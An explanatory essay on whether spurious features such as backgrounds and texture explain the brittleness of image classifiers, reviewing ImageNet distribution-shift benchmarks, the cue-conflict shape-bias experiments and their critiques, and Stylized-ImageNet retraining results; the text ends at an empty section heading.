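# Are spurious features the cause of brittleness in computer vision models?

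## What brittleness and spurious features are

Image classification is the task of giving a picture its correct label, such as "tabby cat" or "oven". The best programs for this are deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple adjustable units and learn from labelled examples. Most research on them uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with roughly 1,300 training pictures per class and another 50,000 pictures, the validation set, for measuring accuracy. By some measures, the best networks surpassed people on ImageNet years ago. But they are often brittle, meaning that they lose a lot of accuracy when the pictures change in ways that people hardly notice or easily cope with, such as a little noise, an unusual background, or a drawing in place of a photograph.

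Two papers shaped the best-known explanation of brittleness, which is that networks learn cues that predict the label in their training images but that people would not rely on. In *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) found that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the dominant design of the time, tend to label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) studied images that an attacker has altered imperceptibly to fool a network. According to the summary in *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), they concluded that such images are a by-product of fragile but useful patterns in the training data.

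### Why any predictive pattern helps

In formal terms a classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a label. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, state the goal in the standard way. Pictures x with true labels y come from some distribution D, and the aim is to find the f with the lowest expected error:

L(f, D) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y, for (x, y) drawn from D.

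Nobody knows D, so researchers estimate this quantity by the share of mistakes, L(f, S), on a test set S. Training approaches the goal in small steps. The network computes a probability for each class, and a loss function assigns a higher penalty the lower the probability of the correct class. An algorithm then shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty.

This procedure makes no reference to objects, parts or shapes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in their review article *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that training a network only to tell classes apart favours any feature sufficient for doing so on the given data, however that feature relates to the rest of the object. They add that the usual loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

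Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, give the example of telling sea turtles from tortoises. A tortoise has a domed shell and a sea turtle a flat one, but photos also tend to show sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land. Some invented numbers illustrate how minimising error can favour the setting over the shell. Suppose half the training pictures show each animal, and the setting matches the animal in 95% of them. Suppose also that a network can read the shell correctly in 92% of pictures, because glare and odd angles spoil the rest, and that the two cues err independently. If an animal on land has a shell that looks flat, the odds are 0.05 × 0.92 for a sea turtle against 0.95 × 0.08 for a tortoise, or 0.046 to 0.076. The chance of a sea turtle is only 38%, so the answer with the lowest expected error is "tortoise".

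For these training data, the best classifier limited to those two cues follows the setting whenever the setting and shell disagree. It scores 95% on new pictures from the same source, while a rule that uses only the shell scores 92%. On pictures where the setting is no longer correlated with the animal, the first classifier drops to 50% and the shell rule stays at 92%. The objective and the data produce this failure even when the learning works correctly.

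### Adversarial examples, corruptions and natural shifts

Test images sampled the same way as the training images are in-distribution, and they cannot expose such a rule. Brittleness shows up on out-of-distribution (OoD) images, which are sampled some other way.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered very slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker searches for the change that most harms that particular model's performance, within a limit on the change's size. A corruption is damage to an image that isn't aimed at the model, such as noise, blur or fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, describe adversarial robustness as worst-case accuracy under small changes, and corruption robustness as average accuracy over common kinds of corruption.

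The ImageNet-C test set applies 15 types of corruption, at five strengths each, to the ImageNet validation images. A network's score is its error rate divided by that of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. On clean images ResNet-50, a later and widely used network, makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%). On the corrupted images the ratio averages 77%, so part of the progress on clean images did not extend to corrupted ones.

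In a natural shift, the test pictures are unaltered but differ from the training pictures in source, setting or style. The mildest of the common tests is ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues gathered 10,000 new pictures by repeating ImageNet's collection process, with the same photo-sharing site, a similar upload period and the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models. Because ImageNet-V2 was meant to copy the original, not everyone counts it as a shift. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), for example, lists it among the in-distribution tests.

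ImageNet-A is deliberately much harsher. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected web photographs for 200 ImageNet classes, discarded every picture that their ResNet-50 networks classified correctly, and hand-picked 7,500 clear ones from the rest. For dragonflies, 8,925 of 81,413 pictures passed the filter, and 80 of those ended up in the test set. DenseNet-121, which wasn't used in the filtering, gets about 2% of ImageNet-A right, while the team estimates human accuracy at about 90%. Despite the paper's title, the images are a natural shift and not adversarial examples in the sense above, because nobody altered them. DenseNet-121's low accuracy shows that different networks share blind spots, but it doesn't measure how often they fail on ordinary photographs.

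Two other test sets change the style of the images. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, built ImageNet-R from 30,000 renditions of objects in 200 classes, including paintings, embroidery, origami and toys. ResNet-50's error rises from 7.9% on ordinary photographs of those classes to 63.9% on the renditions. ImageNet-Sketch, by Wang and colleagues, matches the ImageNet validation set in classes and size but contains only images that look like hand drawings. AlexNet correctly classifies 56.5% of the original validation images, according to Recht and colleagues, and about 12% of the sketches, according to *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020).

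For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers photograph household objects in their own homes, with instructions that randomized the background, rotation and viewpoint. Performance on the resulting 50,000 images is 40–45% lower than on ImageNet. The team attributes the drop to these controls, but because they cover three factors at once, we can't tell from the total drop alone how much backgrounds contributed.

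These shifts do not respond to the same remedies. *The Many Faces of Robustness* tests models on ImageNet-R and on shopfronts from Google StreetView. Training on distorted or restyled copies of the pictures reduced errors on ImageNet-R's renditions, but it hardly helped when models trained on North American shopfronts were tested on French ones. Error rates there roughly doubled regardless of the method. Any explanation that attributes all brittleness to a single cause has to account for that difference.

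### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A core feature is a property of the image that is part of what makes the label true, such as the flat shell of a sea turtle. A spurious feature occurs with the label in the training data but is not part of what makes it true, such as the sea around the turtle, so the link may not hold in other data. Singla and Feizi (2021) use a similar distinction in *Salient ImageNet* and looked for both kinds of feature. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five internal features that contributed most to a network's prediction of that class. They showed crowd workers the image regions each feature responds to and asked whether those regions belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, including fingers for "band aid" and food for "plate". Singla and Feizi chose classes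 on which models do especially well or especially badly, so this proportion is not an estimate for ImageNet as a whole.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual test data and fails outside it. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) place shortcuts within a nested series of rules and illustrate the series with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right.

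1. The widest set holds every possible rule, including useless ones, such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel.
2. Some rules fit the training pictures. A rule that fits them and then fails on new pictures from the same source rests on accidents of the sample, which is the familiar problem of overfitting.
3. Some rules also work on new in-distribution pictures. In the toy task one can judge by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. Shortcuts belong at this level.
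4. The intended solution, here judging by shape, keeps working when researchers move the figures around or change their size.

A simple three-layer network trained on these pictures learned to classify them by location, and its accuracy fell to chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over location. When several rules fit the training data, the one a network learns depends partly on its design. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in the image, so it could not have learned to classify by location.

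A shortcut can rely on a feature that isn't spurious. Wrinkled grey skin is arguably part of what makes an animal an elephant, and Geirhos and colleagues describe texture as an important attribute that networks wrongly treat as the whole definition of the object. A classifier that uses only skin texture will misclassify a cat-shaped image with elephant texture, even though skin is a reasonable cue. Evidence that networks rely on texture is therefore evidence of a shortcut, but it doesn't establish that texture is a spurious feature.

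### Why "spurious" and "non-robust" differ

A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary images, including new ones, but a tiny deliberate change to the image can reverse its link to the label. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on why it goes with the label, while its robustness depends on how large a change an attacker needs to turn it against the label. Core and spurious features can therefore each be robust or non-robust, as these illustrations for the class "cow" show.

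| | A tiny change cannot reverse the link | A tiny change can reverse the link (non-robust) |
|---|---|---|
| **Core** | The outline of the animal | A faint, fine-grained pattern in its coat |
| **Spurious** | A field of grass in the background | A faint trace left by the camera that took most of the cow pictures |

The link between cows and grass breaks when a cow walks onto a beach, but an attacker who wants to remove the grass has to repaint much of the picture. A cow's coat pattern stays with it on the beach, but an attacker can overwrite the pattern with changes too small for anyone to see. A network that used no spurious features could therefore still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, and a network that resists small attacks could still mistake a cow on sand for a camel.

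Much of the literature groups both problems together. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) do so by treating an adversarial attack as a kind of out-of-distribution test, but they say only that adversarial examples can "at least partly" be interpreted as a consequence of shortcut learning.

### Three claims about causes

Researchers differ in how strongly they blame spurious features for brittleness. Singla and Feizi call reliance on them "a root cause" of deep models' unreliability. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, more cautiously call shortcut learning "a common cause" of brittleness under distribution shift. Such phrases can cover three claims: that models use spurious features, that this use causes some of their failures, and that it causes most of them.

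To show that a model uses a spurious feature, researchers have to change that feature, leave the object alone and check whether the prediction changes. Heatmaps, which colour the regions of an image that contribute most to a prediction, are weaker evidence because they often cover both the object and its surroundings. Singla and Feizi show one that covers both a cougar and some wires, and they needed another technique to establish that the feature in question responded to the wires.

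A model can use a spurious feature and still be right. A network may give some weight to water and still label a beached sea turtle correctly because it gives more weight to the shell. To show that spurious features cause some failures, researchers need a modest number of cases in which a wrong answer becomes right when they restore the usual cue, or remove the model's dependence on it, and keep everything else the same.

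To test the claim that spurious features cause most failures, researchers need to measure what share of all lost accuracy these features cause, using images that nobody selected with the suspected cause in mind. ImageNet-A is unsuitable because it excludes pictures that networks classified correctly, partly to remove those that networks could classify using a simple spurious cue. This leaves an unusually large share of pictures in which the usual cue is missing. Researchers also need to measure rival causes, such as blur, small objects, odd viewpoints and doubtful labels, on the same images.

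### Dividing up a loss of accuracy

Suppose a classifier scores 90% in-distribution and 60% on a shifted set. Researchers then place the objects from the shifted set on the backgrounds that usually accompany them in the training data, and accuracy rises to 68%. Backgrounds account for 8 of the 30 lost points, or about 27%. This is good evidence that the model uses backgrounds and that doing so causes some of its failures. It is also evidence that backgrounds don't cause most of the failures on this set, although other spurious features may cause some of the remaining 22-point loss.

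Even the figure of 8 needs careful interpretation, for two reasons. First, causes can interact. Suppose restoring the usual viewpoints alone raises accuracy from 60% to 66%, and restoring both viewpoints and backgrounds raises it to 80%. Restoring backgrounds then adds 8 points if researchers do it first and 14 if they do it second, and neither number is uniquely correct. Second, a familiar background can correct an error that something else caused. If a cow is too blurred to recognise, putting grass behind it may bring back the right answer, even though the blur caused the failure. People also recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, though a missing context hurts them much less.

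Recht and colleagues attempted a real attribution when they tried to explain the drop on ImageNet-V2. Write S and D for the original test set and its distribution, S′ and D′ for the new ones, and L(S) for a given model's error on S. The rise in error then splits exactly into three parts:

L(S′) − L(S) = [L(S′) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(S)].

The first bracket is chance variation in which new pictures were drawn. With 10,000 images it should stay within about one point, too little to explain a drop of 11 to 14 points. The last bracket is the effect of researchers tuning their models to the old test set for years. If that were the main cause, later models should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones, but they lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions.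 The team found that it could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate pictures, and concluded that models fail on slightly "harder" images.

Calling the pictures "harder" describes the drop in accuracy more than it explains it, since a picture may be hard because a familiar background is missing. The size of the drop is also disputed. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) identified statistical biases in how ImageNet-V2 was built. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports their estimate that correcting for these biases shrinks the drop to 3.6%.

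## Tests of whether networks recognise texture or shape

Recht and colleagues looked for the causes of a loss of accuracy, whereas other researchers choose a single cue and test whether networks use it. They have studied texture most, meaning surface patterns such as fur, scales or brickwork rather than the object's shape.

When Geirhos and colleagues studied the question in 2018, the evidence was mixed. Visualisations of CNNs often showed inner units that respond to object parts such as wheels, which suggested that networks assemble shapes from smaller pieces. But Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had limited a ResNet-50 to windows of 33 by 33 pixels, on pictures 224 pixels wide. Most objects don't fit in a window that size, yet the network had the right label among its five best guesses for 86.4% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network.

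### The cue-conflict experiment

The team first tried removing texture by turning photographs of objects into black silhouettes or line drawings of their edges. People recognised these far better than networks did. This could mean that networks depend on texture, or that they cope badly with any picture that looks unlike a photograph. The team therefore wanted pictures that looked broadly like photographs but whose shape matched one label and whose texture matched another.

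The researchers collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and clock. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Animal textures were patches of skin or fur, while textures for manufactured objects were often many copies of the object side by side, such as bottles. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so that a network's later failure to respond to a cat's shape or an elephant's skin could not be due to a poor source picture.

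They then merged the two kinds of picture by style transfer. This method adjusts the pixels of an image, step by step, until a trained network responds to it in two prescribed ways. To keep the cat's layout, the responses have to resemble the responses to the cat picture, position by position. To bring in the elephant's skin, the method matches a set of statistics computed from the skin picture, one for each pair of the network's features i and j:

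G(i, j) = the sum over all positions p of Fᵢ(p) × Fⱼ(p),

where Fᵢ(p) is the strength of feature i at position p. Because the sum runs over the whole picture, these statistics record which features occur together but not where.

The team made 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis excludes the 80 images in which the two categories were the same. The team mapped the four networks' ImageNet predictions to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

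Human observers saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither texture nor shape, and observers were told that there was no right or wrong answer. The study included nine experiments with 97 observers and 48,560 trials, but only ten people did the main cue-conflict task.

The ten people tested chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that named either the shape or the texture. AlexNet did so in 42.9%, GoogLeNet in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and VGG-16 in 17.2%. A network trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, had a similar bias towards texture, as did very deep, very wide and very compact networks trained on ImageNet.

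### What the shape-bias figure leaves out

These percentages are the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers).

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 conflict images and gives the shape label for 150, the texture label for 530 and some other label for 320. Its shape bias is 150 ÷ 680, or 22%. The calculation excludes the 320 other answers, so a network with 15 shape answers, 53 texture answers and 932 others would also score 22%, although it hardly recognises anything in the images.

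Networks often give neither the shape label nor the texture label. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report that their standard ResNet-50 gave the shape label for 11.7% of the images, the texture label for 48.4%, and neither for the remaining 39.9%. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

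The shape-bias ratio can also rise without any greater use of shape. Hermann and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to classify objects and another to predict how far an image had been rotated, then fitted an ImageNet classifier on top of each. The rotation network had the higher shape bias, 32.3% against 21.9%, but it gave the shape label about as often as the other network, for 14.2% of images against 13.5%. Nearly all of the difference in shape bias arose because the rotation network gave the texture label less often, for 29.8% of images against 48.2%.

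### Where the bias comes from

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) could prefer texture because of their design or because of how people train them. Hermann and colleagues first tested whether CNNs have trouble learning shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. The clearest of their three image sets used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a different large letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Since the architecture does not prevent a CNN from classifying by shape, the team looked for the cause in ImageNet training.

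Data augmentation, which randomly alters training pictures so that the network sees more variety, had the largest effect. The standard method crops each picture to a random part, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A small crop from a photograph of a dog may contain plenty of fur but not the dog's outline. When Hermann and colleagues always cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

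They then kept random cropping and added other alterations one after another. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it, and the column of other answers shows the remainder after the shape and texture answers.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
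| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 40.5% | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 44.0% | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + more frequent alterations | 33.3% | 27.1% | 39.6% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

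Here the shape bias rose because the network really did give more shape answers, more than three times as many by the end.

Training objectives and architectures had smaller effects. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, which teaches a network without labels to match differently altered versions of the same picture, had a shape bias of 37.0%. But a network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the objective. Replacing convolution with attention, which lets a network weight nearby positions according to their content, barely changed shape bias (20.2% against 23.2%). Three networks modelled on the primate visual system had shape biases from 14.9% to 36.7%.

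Texture-biased networks also contain information about shape that they don't use. Hermann and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional stage. The classifier correctly identified the shape category of 66.2% of the conflict images and the texture category of 80.9%, compared with 6.25% by chance. Some of the shape information was lost in the next step, when the network averaged its responses over all positions.

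### Objections to the images and the answer screen

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original finding. One objection is that style transfer copies colours and pieces of contours as well as texture. When a network labels a boat drawn in "chair texture" as a chair, it may be responding to the chairs' colours or contours.

Critics also object that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including what used to be a white background, while the shape occupies only part of it. CNNs pool evidence from all positions, so the texture label gets more support even if the network has no preference for texture. A control experiment in the original study is consistent with this objection. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was less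 pronounced. They considered those images harder to interpret, however, because a filled silhouette does not cleanly separate shape from texture.

The remaining objection is that the human observers answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' outlines, so an unsure observer could have matched the outline in the image to one on the screen. This might have inflated the human figure of 95.9%, but it can't have affected the networks, which saw no icons.

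Burgert and colleagues add, more generally, that a conflict between cues shows which one a network follows, but not how much it needs each. A network might follow texture when texture is conspicuous and still classify ordinary photographs well without it.

### Removing one cue at a time

Their own test directly measures how much networks need each kind of cue. They took 800 ImageNet validation pictures in the same 16 categories, damaged one kind of cue at a time and recorded what fraction of the original accuracy remained. To damage the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

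Twenty people did the same task. Each saw only one version of any picture and answered by choosing a written category name or clicking "not clear", which avoids the problem with the icons. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept. It includes a vision transformer (ViT), which compares all patches of a picture with one another, and a ViT from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions.

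| | Overall shape damaged | Local shape damaged | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was damaged. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% when local shape was damaged, which is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' conclusion that training matters a great deal. Some of that improvement may be specific to this test, because modern recipes alter training images in ways that resemble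 the damage in the test.

The comparison between 80% and 28% is weaker than it appears, because the two kinds of damage differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the measured texture, whereas the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the measured shape. A network could lose less accuracy in the texture test simply because half of the texture was still there. They acknowledge that suppression is only partial.

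They also acknowledge that shuffling can leave artefacts, because it creates a grid of false edges. As a control, they drew the grid lines onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone cut the basic ResNet-50's accuracy to 54% of its original level, while full shuffling cut it to 7%. The artefact doesn't explain the whole effect, but it could account for a large part of it in this network. ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, kept 91% of its accuracy with the lines and 35% with the shuffle, so the false edges mattered much less for that network.

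The choice of pictures also affects the scores. Most of the 800 were the ones a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and these probably contain several strong cues, so a network can lose one and still answer correctly. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy with texture reduced, compared with 80% on the selected pictures, although choosing among 1,000 labels is also harder. With local shape damaged, it kept 24%. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes, so the ranking doesn't depend on the selected pictures.

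Part of the disagreement is over the definition of texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture and accept that a texture can contain small shapes. Burgert and colleagues define texture more narrowly, as repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and class the contours of an object's parts as shape. Both would say that a network relies on local cues if it recognises a cat by an ear and a patch of striped fur, but only Burgert and colleagues would call the ear a shape cue.

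The findings also have much in common. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the pieces of the 3 by 3 grid were shuffled, so it relies little on the object's overall arrangement. It lost 20% of its accuracy to the smoothing filter while people lost 2%, so it depends on fine surface detail much more than people do. The suppression test undermines only the stronger claim that texture dominates everything else.

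The cues a network relies on also vary with its training data. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

### Testing each cue on its own

The most direct response so far is *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026). They agree with Burgert and colleagues that ResNet-50 does not rely strongly on texture, but they think the suppression test doesn't fully account for low-level texture cues and still depends on ratios. They criticise the original images more. In their study of 88 participants, people often disagreed about which texture a conflict image contained. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

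Measured shape bias also depends on which labels the networks can choose from. When CNNs could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape of a conflict image 4% of the time on average and the texture 21% of the time. With the benchmark's restricted set of labels, the averages were 20% and 30%. Dividing the shape average by the sum of the two averages gives a shape bias of 16% with all ImageNet classes and 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and images.

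Kim and colleagues replaced the conflict images with 6,000 images that each present one cue. Ten categories, including clocks and hourglasses, test shape, and ten others, including strawberries and brain coral, test texture. They score a network by the position r of the correct label in its full ranking of classes:

sensitivity to a cue = the average of 1 ÷ r over all images that show the cue.

The correct label scores 1 if the network ranks it first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. A network's texture preference is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of its texture and shape sensitivities. ResNet-50 scores 0.49 on this measure, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images.

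Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to raise its error, shows why sensitivity to texture and sensitivity to shape are reported separately. On the conflict images, it appears to shift networks' preference strongly towards shape. On the new images, it caused no significant shift in preference and did not make networks more sensitive to either cue.

The new benchmark has its own weaknesses. No image contains competing cues, so the test measures whether a network can use each cue alone. A network might be equally able to use both but still follow texture whenever they conflict. The team also chose categories that networks and people could easily recognise from the intended cue, and different categories might give a balance other than 0.49. They validated the benchmark partly by checking that it gave the results they expected for each training method, which is weak support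 where those expectations are in question.

### Shape bias in newer models

Models trained on images and text together tend to use shape more than the CNNs of 2018 did. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model to answer questions about pictures, on the original conflict images. When asked to pick one of the 16 categories, the models had shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%. CLIP ViT-L/14, the image network inside many of them, has a shape bias of about 60%. The only models Gavrikov and colleagues know of that reach the human level of 96% are classifiers built from image generators.

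These figures depend on how the question is worded. Gavrikov and colleagues could move the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, from 49% to 72% by changing the prompt, with little effect on how often it named one of the two cues. They searched for the best wording on the test images themselves, so the range shows what is possible, not what ordinary use would produce. Instructions affect people in a similar way, though observers in the original study who were told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%.

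The shape bias ratio also leaves out refusals, so it doesn't reflect that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, refused to answer 131 of the 1,280 questions. All of the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

The choice of test still affects whether recent image networks appear to prefer texture or shape. Kim and colleagues examined three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The models showed no consistent preference for shape on the conflict images, but all three showed a significant one on the single-cue images. DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels, also preferred shape on the single-cue images.

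### From using a cue to failing because of it

None of these experiments shows that a cue causes the failures described in the previous section, and the cue-conflict test could not do so even with perfect images. A cat with elephant skin has no true label, so answering "elephant" does not lower a network's accuracy. Suppressing a cue does produce real errors, but the researchers create them by damaging the picture. We can't infer from ResNet-50's drop in accuracy under the smoothing filter how many of its mistakes on other images, for example the paintings in ImageNet-R, happen because the usual texture is missing.

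Texture can also be the right cue to use, since dog breeds often have similar outlines but different coats. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared an ordinary CNN with one whose filters cover a wider area, a change earlier work had linked to greater shape bias. They retrained only the last layer of each on several small datasets. The shape-biased network did better on sketches, 57.6% against 54.5%, but much worse on dog breeds, 45.0% against 71.5%. Wider filters may change more than the balance between shape and texture, so reduced use of texture may not explain all of that 26.5-point loss.

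The networks that Hermann and colleagues trained show that shape bias and robustness can be only loosely connected. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose by 8.1 points over the whole series in their table. Colour distortion alone brought 5.7 of those points, while raising shape bias by only about 6. The remaining steps raised shape bias by another 36 points but sketch accuracy by just 2.4. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell during those later steps, which may have hidden some of the benefit of greater shape bias. Colour distortion may have helped with sketches simply by making the network less dependent on colours that sketches lack.

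## Retraining networks on images without reliable texture

The cue experiments tested networks after training. Geirhos and colleagues also changed which cues were available during training, which can show whether a network that uses texture less also fails less often. They concluded, in their paper's title, that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness".

### Stylized-ImageNet

Stylized-ImageNet is a training set made by redrawing every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A redrawn lemur keeps its outline and label, but its texture comes from an unrelated painting, so texture no longer predicts the label.

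The team did not reuse the slow style transfer behind the cue-conflict images. For the training set they chose a faster method, partly because there were over a million pictures to convert and partly so that the networks would not meet the same kind of stylised image in training and in the shape-bias test. The faster method runs a picture through a network and rescales each feature i so that its mean and standard deviation match those of the painting:

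new Fᵢ(p) = σ′ᵢ × (Fᵢ(p) − μᵢ) ÷ σᵢ + μ′ᵢ.

Fᵢ(p) is the strength of feature i at position p, μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the photograph, and μ′ᵢ and σ′ᵢ are the same quantities for the painting. Suppose a feature has strengths 1 and 3 at two positions, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If the painting has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the new strengths are 6 and 14. The second position still has the stronger response, so the photograph's layout survives. A second network then turns the features back into an image.

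To check that local cues were no longer enough, the team used Brendel and Bethge's networks with restricted windows. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had the right label among its five best guesses (top-5 accuracy) for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10.0% of stylised ones. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylised pictures.

Training on the stylised pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures had a top-5 accuracy of 16.4% on stylised ones, while one trained on stylised pictures reached 82.6% on ordinary ones. The team took this as a sign that features learned without reliable texture generalise better. However, they started the stylised training from a network that had already learned from ordinary ImageNet, so some of the 82.6% may be left over from that earlier training.

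### Accuracy and robustness after retraining

The team compared four ways of training ResNet-50. The table gives each network's top-1 accuracy, which counts only its best guess, and its ImageNet-C error relative to AlexNet's, where lower is better. It also gives mAP50, a score for object detection, which means drawing a box around each object in a picture and naming it. mAP50 counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least 50%.

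| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy (top-1) | ImageNet-C error | Object detection (mAP50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

The claim about accuracy is weakly supported. Training on stylised pictures alone lowered accuracy by 16 points. Only the fourth scheme beat ordinary training, by 0.6 points, and that network had trained for much longer. It started from ImageNet weights, then trained for 45 epochs on the combined set and another 60 on ordinary pictures. The gain in object detection is larger, but it also appears only when training includes ordinary pictures.

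Results on robustness vary between tests. In one set of experiments, the team distorted pictures with noise, lower contrast, filters and other changes for which they already had human results. The network trained only on stylised pictures beat the ordinary one on almost every distortion and came close to human performance, although it had not seen these distortions in training. Blur was the exception, and the team suggested that this was because paintings contain too much fine detail and the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

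On ImageNet-C, the same network was no better than the ordinary one overall. Its relative error was lower under Gaussian noise (71.2 against 79.8) but higher for defocus blur (88.8 against 74.7) and changes in brightness (79.0 against 56.6). The poor overall result is partly because the network was 16 points behind on clean ImageNet pictures, whereas it was only a few points behind on the undistorted pictures in the other experiments. Training on both kinds of picture lowered the error for 13 of the 15 corruptions. Further training on ordinary pictures then undid more than a third of the average improvement.

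Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to shape, arguing that noise, rain and snow easily distort local texture while an object's shape stays relatively stable. But stylising the training set both makes texture useless as a cue and shows the network a far wider range of colours, contrasts and surface patterns than ordinary photographs contain. Varied training images often improve robustness whatever cue the network ends up using. The team would have seen the same results if shape bias were only a side effect of stylised training. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to raise shape bias without adding varied styles, or add the styles while leaving more of the texture in place.

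### Separating shape bias from varied styles

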